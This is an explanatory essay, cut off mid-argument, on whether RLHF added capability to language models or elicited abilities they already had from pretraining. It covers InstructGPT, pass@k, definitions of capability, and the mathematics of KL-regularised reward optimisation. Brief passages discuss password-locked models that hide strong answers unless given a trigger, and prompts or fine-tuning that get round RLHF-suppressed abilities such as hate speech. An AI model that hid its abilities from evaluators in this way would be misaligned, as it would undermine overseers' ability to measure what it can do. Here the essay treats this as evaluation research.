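# Did RLHF Add Capability to Language Models or Elicit What Pretraining Had Already Put There?

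## RLHF, base models and the two views

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In rough outline, people compare answers written by a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, into InstructGPT, and used it again on a newer model to make ChatGPT. Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF gave these models new abilities or made it easy to reach abilities they already had from pretraining, the much larger stage of training on text that came before.

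Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They asked both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, to write a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing prompts, including one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which the frog jumps into a time machine and comes out in an ancient city.

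The training probably did not change the model's French. More than 96% of the data OpenAI used to train InstructGPT was English, so nearly all of the model's French must have come from GPT-3. The three prompts that GPT-3 wrote in response are also in French and stay close to the theme. The visible difference is that InstructGPT carried out the request. It is harder to tell from one example whether GPT-3 could have written an equally good story. Ouyang and colleagues picked the request because it showed the contrast well, though they did not pick among the outputs, and they report that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. They also report that InstructGPT often answers in English when the instruction is in another language.

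### What a base model does

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text, mostly from the internet, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour (GPT-3 has 175 billion), to give the actual next token a higher probability. Pretraining's single objective is to maximise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t.

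Nothing in that expression refers to a user or a request. A model can still learn a great deal from this training, because predicting French requires French grammar, and predicting worked sums is easier for a model that can add. But the model isn't trained to use that knowledge to help anyone. GPT-3's reply to the frog request was a sensible prediction, because a line on a web page asking for a short story about a frog may well belong to a list of writing exercises, and then the next line would be another exercise.

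Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which a base model and an assistant differ in how they respond rather than in knowledge. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's base model, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

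People learned to get useful work from a base model by prompting it, which means writing text whose likely continuation is the answer they want. Prompting changes no weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, distinguished three settings by the number of worked examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without any examples, as in "Translate English to French: cheese =>". A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The model was the same each time, so a base model's score depends partly on how the researcher prompts it.

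It was also uncertain whether prompts added capability or elicited it. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where a model seems to learn a new task from its prompt. Brown and colleagues were more careful, choosing terms that left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognised one from its pretraining.

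### The three steps of RLHF

OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The objective at this stage is still next-token prediction, but every example now consists of a request and a helpful response.

Next comes the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, OpenAI showed contractors between four and nine answers and had them rank these from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI then trained a model of 6 billion parameters to read a prompt and an answer and to output one number, higher for the answers that people preferred. The usual way of tying such numbers to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

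P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if r_A is one point higher, A has about a 73% chance. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learns something like the average preference of a group that often disagreed.

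In the last step, the language model writes answers to prompts from a further set of 31,000, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also lowered the score by a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and that without the penalty the language model can drift outside that range or collapse into repeating one high-scoring kind of answer. In the standard InstructGPT models, OpenAI also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this step to limit losses on other tasks.

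During SFT, the model learns from text that people wrote. During PPO, the model writes all the text itself and people contribute only a grade, through the reward model, so an answer that the model never produces can't earn a reward.

Rafailov and colleagues later simplified the procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

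### Two meanings of the word

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses "RLHF" for methods that collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise the AI system against that reward model. This narrow sense excludes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

In its loose sense, RLHF means everything that happened between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT using RLHF, and described a process that began with supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, followed by reward modelling and several rounds of PPO. The starting model was also newer than GPT-3. It belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. Anyone who attributes the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT to RLHF is therefore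 crediting it with a newer base model and new dialogues as well as the reinforcement learning. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), but accepts that in early 2023 the word covered most of what interested people in the field.

Model names made this worse. OpenAI presented InstructGPT to customers in a January 2022 post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and disclosed in a footnote that the versions on sale came from a "similar but slightly different training method". Its model index later listed text-davinci-002, which many users had taken for an RLHF model, as trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs, without PPO. Some early reports on the effects of RLHF therefore described models that were not trained with RLHF in the narrow sense.

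Much of the dispute depends on what a writer means by RLHF. In the narrow sense, it is optimisation against a reward model, applied to a model that has already learned from demonstrations. In the loose sense, it is all the later training of a base model, including supervised fine-tuning, which could also add something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, wherever they come from. Examples written by a person or a stronger model may contain behaviour that the base model would rarely or never have produced.

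### Elicited or created

The best-known statement of the elicitation view is in OpenAI's January 2022 post. The company wrote that one way to think about the process is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompt engineering alone. It reasoned that the procedure had a limited ability to teach the model anything new compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data. The figures in Ouyang and colleagues' paper are consistent with the compute claim. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, and the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

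That is a good reason to doubt that InstructGPT learned French, history or how short stories work from its contractors, but a weaker reason to think it learned nothing new. The size of a training run limits how much a model can learn but doesn't determine what it learns, and 2% might be more than enough for a narrow skill.

Jozdien (2023), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, took the view further, arguing that even following instructions was not a new capability, since base GPT-3 would do it when given the request in a plain question-and-answer format. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes furthest in its discussion of reasoning, which treats pretraining as a ceiling, so that no amount of later training can draw out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

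Elicitation in this sense can produce large gains. Lambert compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, with the team improving the aerodynamics and other systems around it during the season. He thinks the best teams gain more from those improvements than from a new year's chassis. He also cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released a second version with new post-training and mostly unchanged pretraining, and the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. A large jump in scores is therefore compatible with both views.

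The argument that RLHF added capability starts with its training objective. Pretraining rewards a model for matching existing text, whereas RLHF rewards it for producing text that people rate highly. Casper and colleagues say this lets models go beyond modelling the distribution of their training data. They add that people can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it. If so, feedback can in principle train a model to do better than the best example anyone has written for it.

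Human comparisons can create a behaviour that pretraining did not supply. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the paper that popularised the modern method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 human comparisons and less than an hour of training to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. The robot had no pretraining on human behaviour from which a backflip could be elicited. But it started from nothing and was free to try anything, while InstructGPT started from GPT-3 and was penalised for straying from a fine-tuned version of that model, so it doesn't follow that human comparisons created new behaviours in InstructGPT too.

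Lambert no longer defends elicitation as a general account. He expects it to hold for light post-training but to fail for frontier models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute. He puts that share at about 5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, well above OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT, and it has grown in later runs. Most of this growth, however, is in training on problems with checkable answers rather than on human preferences.

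Li and Liu think the name of the training method can't settle whether it added capability or elicited it. They would ask whether training made a model more likely to do things already within its practical reach, or brought new things within reach. Neither side denies that InstructGPT was far more useful than GPT-3 to someone who typed a plain request, but the two sides disagree about what GPT-3 could have done for a user who worked harder to get a good answer.

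The question also matters to people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. RLHF on language models came out of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of that research to its product. If RLHF created new abilities, researchers who meant to make AI safer also made it more powerful. That criticism is weaker if RLHF brought out what GPT-3 already had, but then a base model may have abilities that nobody has yet found the right prompt for. A tester who asks for something dangerous and gets nonsense back can't conclude that the model lacks the ability.

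## What it means for a model to have a capability already

Whether a model already had an ability depends on how much effort a tester may use to bring it out. A claim about what GPT-3 could already do therefore needs a stated budget, which is the amount of prompting, sampling or training a tester may use before counting the ability as absent. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model reliably show one it could already show within that budget, and creates an ability if the model could not show it within the budget before. The same training run can count as elicitation under a large budget and creation under a small one.

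### Two readings that make the question trivial

Without a budget, "already had" could mean that the base model gives the right answer some probability above zero. Every base model passes that test for every answer. A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So the base model gives some chance to every text it has room for, including correct proofs and working programs, and later training could never create anything. (Some sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens, but the person running the model chooses the method.)

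In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) use an imaginary model to show that a model can lack a capability even if it could produce the right answers. Their model, UNIFORM, ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary, so it could give any answer that a real language model gives. They still conclude that very few claims about what UNIFORM is able to do are true.

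One could instead count a capability only if it shows in the model's first answer to a plain request. Every improvement would then be a new ability, even one that comes from rewording the prompt. GPT-3 would have gained some knowledge of trivia each time Brown and colleagues put worked examples before a question, and lost it when they removed the examples.

To avoid this, Harding and Sharadin borrow the distinction between competence and performance from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what someone is able to do, and performance is what they do on a given occasion. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get one wrong if he is distracted or the room is dark. A language model's performance is at least as sensitive to circumstances, since its scores change with the prompt, the sampling method and even how software splits the text into tokens.

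### A good prompt

An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, gives a definition that falls between these extremes. Codex is a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. The definition counts a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or by "model surgery". It also allows any other technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". That last clause is circular, because applying it requires already knowing which techniques add capabilities. But researchers can at least try prompting and light fine-tuning.

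If a prompt works, the model didn't need more training to do the task. A failure is much weaker evidence that it did, because a better prompt might have worked. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained good code, and that the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. A tester who used only the buggy prompts would have underrated Codex, especially the larger models.

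A model can also answer correctly without having the capability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking it for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't done any addition. Changing 23 to 24 shows this, because the model still answers 57.

### Many samples

A tester can also ask the same question many times. Chen and colleagues did this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote by hand, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample independently succeeds with probability p, then

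pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k samples fail. A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@100 of about 63%. One that is right once in a million tries has a pass@256 of about 0.03%, and would need a million samples to reach 63%.

| Success rate per sample | pass@100 | pass@256 | pass@1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 23% | almost 100% |
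| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 63% |

In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this estimate over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n include no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 200 and k = 100, the fraction is (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), or about 0.25, and the estimate is 75%. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the first formula is simpler and gives 63%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. Their own estimate can be far off for a single problem, since an unlucky batch of 200 might contain no correct answer, but the errors cancel over many batches. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the method assumes independent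 samples and an n reasonably large compared with k.

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. It could therefore solve most of the extra problems, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues show three problems that a single Codex sample solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, Codex is practically certain to solve each of the two easier problems at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the hardest.

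To benefit from 100 samples, however, a user has to find a good one. Codex-S, a version that OpenAI tuned further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. So most of the gain was available only to users who had a way of checking answers, which is easy enough for code with tests but harder for a short story.

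Drawing more samples also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@10 of 94%. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability for AI evaluation, describes a way to account for guessing that comes from the study of human test-takers. It assumes that someone with the necessary skills slips with probability s, and so answers correctly with probability 1 − s, while someone without them guesses correctly with probability g. Suppose that a skilled model slips 90% of the time and an unskilled one guesses correctly 1% of the time. Over 100 samples, the skilled model is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the unskilled one also has a 63% chance. Drawing more samples therefore makes a tester less likely to miss a hidden skill but more likely to credit a model with a skill it lacks.

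The best temperature (a setting that controls how varied the samples are) can depend on the number of tries. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for 100. Comparing models at one fixed temperature can therefore be unfair to one of them.

### A little training

If a small amount of fine-tuning produces an ability, the model probably had most of what it needed beforehand. Harding and Sharadin accept this as indirect evidence, and suggest that the compute required could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. They call it indirect because fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model that passes the test is, strictly speaking, a different model from the original.

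The inference can also go wrong. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports experiments on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. The researchers left the internal weights random and trained only the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. These networks reached perfect accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks tested, including modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks had not been pretrained, so pretraining can't have supplied this ability. A tester who trains a small part of a base model and sees it learn to add should run the same training on a random network before concluding that the base model could already add.

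Codex is an example of heavier fine-tuning, since OpenAI trained it on 100 billion tokens. GPT models of similar size scored close to zero on HumanEval even with 100 samples per problem, so by that measure the ability to write programs that solve these problems was new. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but gave no better final results than starting without one. This makes it hard to describe the fine-tuning as eliciting what GPT already had.

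A model's behaviour before training can't always show whether it already has a capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same zero-shot score, and that both eliciting and teaching can raise the score as the data grow. The paper proposes measuring, in bits, how much generalisable information the training writes into the weights.

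### Accessible support

Li and Liu combine these budgets in one idea, accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice with finite sampling, search and training. Elicitation then works within this set, and creation changes it. They divide behaviours into four regimes.

Some behaviours are stable, meaning that the base model already produces them under ordinary sampling and training only makes them more consistent. Li and Liu think many forms of instruction following, formatting and style are stable in this sense. But whether a behaviour counts as stable depends on the prompt. GPT-3 didn't carry out the frog request as worded, though it might have with a better prompt.

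Other behaviours are rare but appear in a large enough sample. Training with a reward can raise the probability of a rare, high-scoring answer until it becomes the usual one. A benchmark score can then rise sharply even though the model does nothing it couldn't do before. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake this for the creation of a new capability. To check, they would look for the behaviour in a larger sample from the base model. They also think a fair comparison with reinforcement learning would use supervised fine-tuning on examples that a reward model or checker had selected, because reinforcement learning's advantage may come from that selection.

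A third group of behaviours requires a chain of unlikely steps, as in long reasoning or work with several tools. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. But if something checks every step and lets the model retry the ones it gets wrong, it needs only about 40 step attempts on average. Li and Liu therefore emphasise how a model's attempts are generated. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, and tools can bring a behaviour within reach when favouring good final answers would not, because there are almost none to favour. They treat this as the main way reinforcement learning could create capabilities.

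Finally, Li and Liu call a behaviour "unsupported" if it has zero probability under the base model, so that reward training has nothing to reinforce and ordinary demonstrations contain nothing to copy. As they note, the softmax gives no text a probability of zero, so no behaviour strictly meets this definition. In practice, the term has to mean a probability too small for any realistic budget. They add that unsupported behaviours may still become possible with new data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture.

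Li and Liu concede that accessible support is a "diagnostic concept" with no unique way of estimating it. Its boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, how answers are judged and the compute available. They also set no number of samples beyond which a rare behaviour counts as unreachable. This is less of a weakness than it seems if researchers state how many samples and how much compute they used.

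### Ability and trying

A budget doesn't fully settle whether a model has a capability, because the model may fail at a task it was never attempting. Philosophers met a similar problem in explaining what people can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific ability using the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve right now. A base model with an unhelpful prompt is in some ways like her, since it may have a general ability that it can't use with that prompt.

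According to the classic conditional analysis, a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two standard objections. The first is that a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses still has the ability to make it, so a single failure can't be decisive. Romy Jaster responds by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. The second objection comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagines a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose it. The conditional analysis wrongly implies that she is able to take one.

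Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to AI. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't assume that the model has a will. For addition, the output should change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does. The tester discards answers that fail this check and measures success on the rest. This rules out the prompt that dictates 57 and correct answers memorised from the training data.

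The account favours elicitation when applied to RLHF. Harding and Sharadin think that, for most capabilities, RLHF changes what a model tries to do, not whether it succeeds when it tries. They give four reasons: RLHF updates the weights little compared with earlier training, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, later fine-tuning easily undoes the effects, and suitable prompts get around them. The last two reasons are good evidence about abilities that RLHF suppressed, such as their example of producing hate speech, but weak evidence about abilities it might have added, because recovering an old behaviour doesn't show that a new one was there before RLHF.

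The account also needs a limit on how many background conditions to test, because it requires only that some suitable set exists, and no tester can try every set. Harding and Sharadin suggest light fine-tuning as a practical substitute for this search.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer takes a model that can add and trains it to refuse all arithmetic. It seems wrong to say that the model can no longer add, and on Harding and Sharadin's account it still can, because it would succeed if it tried. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a related experiment, in which researchers train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers when a password appears at the start and end of the prompt, and a weaker model's answers otherwise. The default password was an ordinary sentence saying that the problem was special and needed care. A tester who doesn't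 know the password may see only the weak answers, although the same weights can produce the strong ones.

But a model might refuse so completely that no prompt could get it to attempt a sum. Harding and Sharadin admit that one would then want to say training had removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. This is the same problem as in the case of the red sweets. A budget gives a clearer answer than the conditional does. The ability is absent if the tester may only write prompts, and present if she may fine-tune the model and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

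A model that is right once in a million tries is like Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny denies that this player has the ability to hit the bull. If training raised the model's success rate to 90%, it would have created a capability for anyone who can draw only 256 samples, but elicited one for someone who can draw several million and check them. The success rate should also be compared with chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular one-token answer once in 50,000 tries, so one success in a million is worse than chance. For a long program that passes a demanding set of tests, the same rate is far above UNIFORM's and suggests that the model has much of what it needs.

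Suppose a model can multiply large numbers only when the prompt explains long multiplication. Unlike the prompt that dictates 57, this explanation also works for numbers the model hasn't seen. The model can therefore carry out the method, but this doesn't show that it could have supplied the method itself. If later training lets it multiply without the explanation, that training elicited the ability to carry out the steps and may have created the ability to recall or devise them. An elicitation budget should therefore specify what the person writing the prompt is allowed to know, so that the model isn't credited with competence an expert put into the prompt.

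The last case is a person who has never played chess but could learn it in a week. She has an aptitude for chess, close to what philosophers call a talent, but she can't play yet, and nobody would say that her teacher elicited her chess. Yet a test that allowed one week of training would count it as elicited. A lapsed player who needs an afternoon to get back into the game is different, even if she loses her first game just as badly, because she only has to be reminded how the knight moves, while the beginner has to be told. For a language model, then, the content of the fine-tuning examples matters as well as their number. If a model succeeds after a hundred examples that only show the desired format, that is better evidence of an existing ability than if the examples explain the rules. Donoway and colleagues would draw the line in a similar place, based on the information the model had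 to absorb.

### Ability, reliability, willingness and steerability

These cases combine four properties that can change independently. Ability is whether the model can succeed within the stated budget. Willingness is how often it attempts the task, and reliability is how often those attempts succeed. Steerability is how well a user can direct the model to the result she wants.

A test score combines how often a model attempts a task with how often its attempts succeed, so it can hide the difference between willingness and reliability. A model that attempts 20% of requests and succeeds in 90% of those attempts scores 18%. If training raises its attempts to 95%, its score rises to about 86%, although it is no better at the task. A second model that attempts 95% of requests but succeeds in only 19% of those attempts also scores about 18%. It would reach the same 86% if training raised its success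 rate to 90%. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to judge whether each answer was a real attempt as well as whether it was correct.

Steerability depends on the user as well as the model. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible result − result the user gets = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result the user gets)

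They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. To measure steerability alone, they took an image that a model had generated and gave people five attempts at a prompt to make the same model reproduce it. The model could produce the image, so any shortfall was a failure of steering. The study covered ten image models, 277 participants and 554 images. Other people judged the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and rewriting the first prompt without having seen the target achieved more than half of that improvement. A smaller study with language models had similar results.

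Vafa and colleagues then let users choose among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts, and used reinforcement learning to decide which suggestions to show. The resulting improvement was more than twice what people achieved by steering with text. Reinforcement learning made the model much more useful by changing how people directed it, without having to widen the range of images it could make. RLHF, by contrast, changes the language model's own weights, so it could affect all four properties at once.

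## What the mathematics of RLHF allows

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF has an exact mathematical solution, which gives the elicitation view some of its best support. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, so an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. But the solution describes perfect training, and actual training differs from it in ways that weaken the argument.

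### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model answers it with y. For InstructGPT the reference was the SFT model, so the result covers only RLHF in the narrow sense. Training looks for a new model p that maximises

J(p) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of the new model's answers. KL(p ‖ p₀), the KL divergence, is the average of ln p(y) − ln p₀(y) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If the new model's answers are all ten times as likely as they were under the reference model, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The objective subtracts β points of reward for each nat, and Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.

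Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Asked for a story about a frog, the model would write the same story every time.

To find the optimum with the penalty, start with a candidate:

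p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × [ln p*(y) − ln p₀(y) + ln Z]

When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the ln p₀(y) terms cancel, leaving

J(p) = β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The new model p appears only in the last term, a penalty for differing from p* that is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same short proof and traces the result to earlier work that treats control as a form of inference.

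### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum this way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the ideal RLHF model as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimum is the reference model's distribution of texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

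The penalty coefficient β determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the same result, compares using a very weak penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong penalty allows only a modest update.

A ban on swearing is an even simpler case. The posterior assigns zero probability to every text that contains a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of the other texts unchanged. Throwing away texts that contain swear words and sampling again would give the same result without training, so it would be odd to say that the ban gave the model a new ability.

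The Bayesian reading favours elicitation because reward cannot produce an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, just as evidence cannot raise a prior of zero. A language model gives every text some probability, so this strict limit never applies. But the optimal policy still only rescales the reference model's probabilities, and the rarer an answer was, the more reward it needs to become likely.

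Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that RLHF is best understood as reinforcement learning. Maximising reward without a KL term makes language models repetitive and less fluent. Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it pulls the model towards a sensible target distribution. If they are right, RLHF leaves little room for the open-ended discovery that people associate with reinforcement learning.

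### How far a reward can lift a rare answer

Suppose that a reference model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, so the odds of a good answer are 1 to 99. At the optimum, these odds grow by a factor of exp(g/β), where g is how much higher the good answer's reward is. The two answers become equally likely when g/β reaches ln 99, which is about 4.6. When g/β is 7, the factor is about 1,097, which raises the odds to about 11 to 1 and the probability of the good answer to about 92%.

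| Reward gap divided by β | Good answer that started at 1% | Good answer that started at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 55% |

If a reference model gives a good answer 1% of the time, 100 samples would probably include one. A user would still feel that the model had learned something if RLHF raised that chance to 92%. Li and Liu note that the exponential can also make a change look sudden, because probability moves quickly to a rare answer once its reward advantage outweighs its initial rarity.

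With OpenAI's settings, however, the formula is a very loose limit. Since β was 0.02, a ratio of 7 needs a reward gap of only 0.14 points, at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer the good answer about 53% of the time. A gap of one full point multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At the true optimum, InstructGPT could have given most of its probability to kinds of answers that the SFT model wrote once in a million tries, as long as the reward model scored them slightly higher.

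A better reason to expect elicitation is that PPO can reward only the answers it samples, whereas the optimum depends on every possible answer. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 256,000 sampled answers to about 31,000 prompts. A kind of answer with a 1% chance on every prompt would have been sampled about 2,560 times. One with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never have been sampled, unless training on other answers had made it more likely.

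### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because it uses the same reward model without changing the language model. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score, so the reference model generated every answer it returns. If RLHF does no better, selecting among the reference model's answers is enough to explain what RLHF achieves.

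Best-of-n can't multiply the probability of any answer by more than n. In the example above, best-of-16 with a perfect reward model would return the good answer 15% of the time, and reaching 92% would take about 250 samples.

Its KL divergence from the reference model follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by reward, and let u be an answer's position on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹), and since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples, this comes to

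ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers long treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper limit. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely and n is not too large, as is usual for long texts.

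In theory, best-of-n raises the average reward almost as much as any method can for a given amount of KL. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum p* then raises the average reward by σ × √(2 × KL), which for 1.8 nats is about 1.9σ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77σ above the mean, or about 92% of the optimum's gain. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and the optimum become equivalent as answers grow longer. Their proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the others and that the reward adds up token by token, and neither condition holds for real language models.

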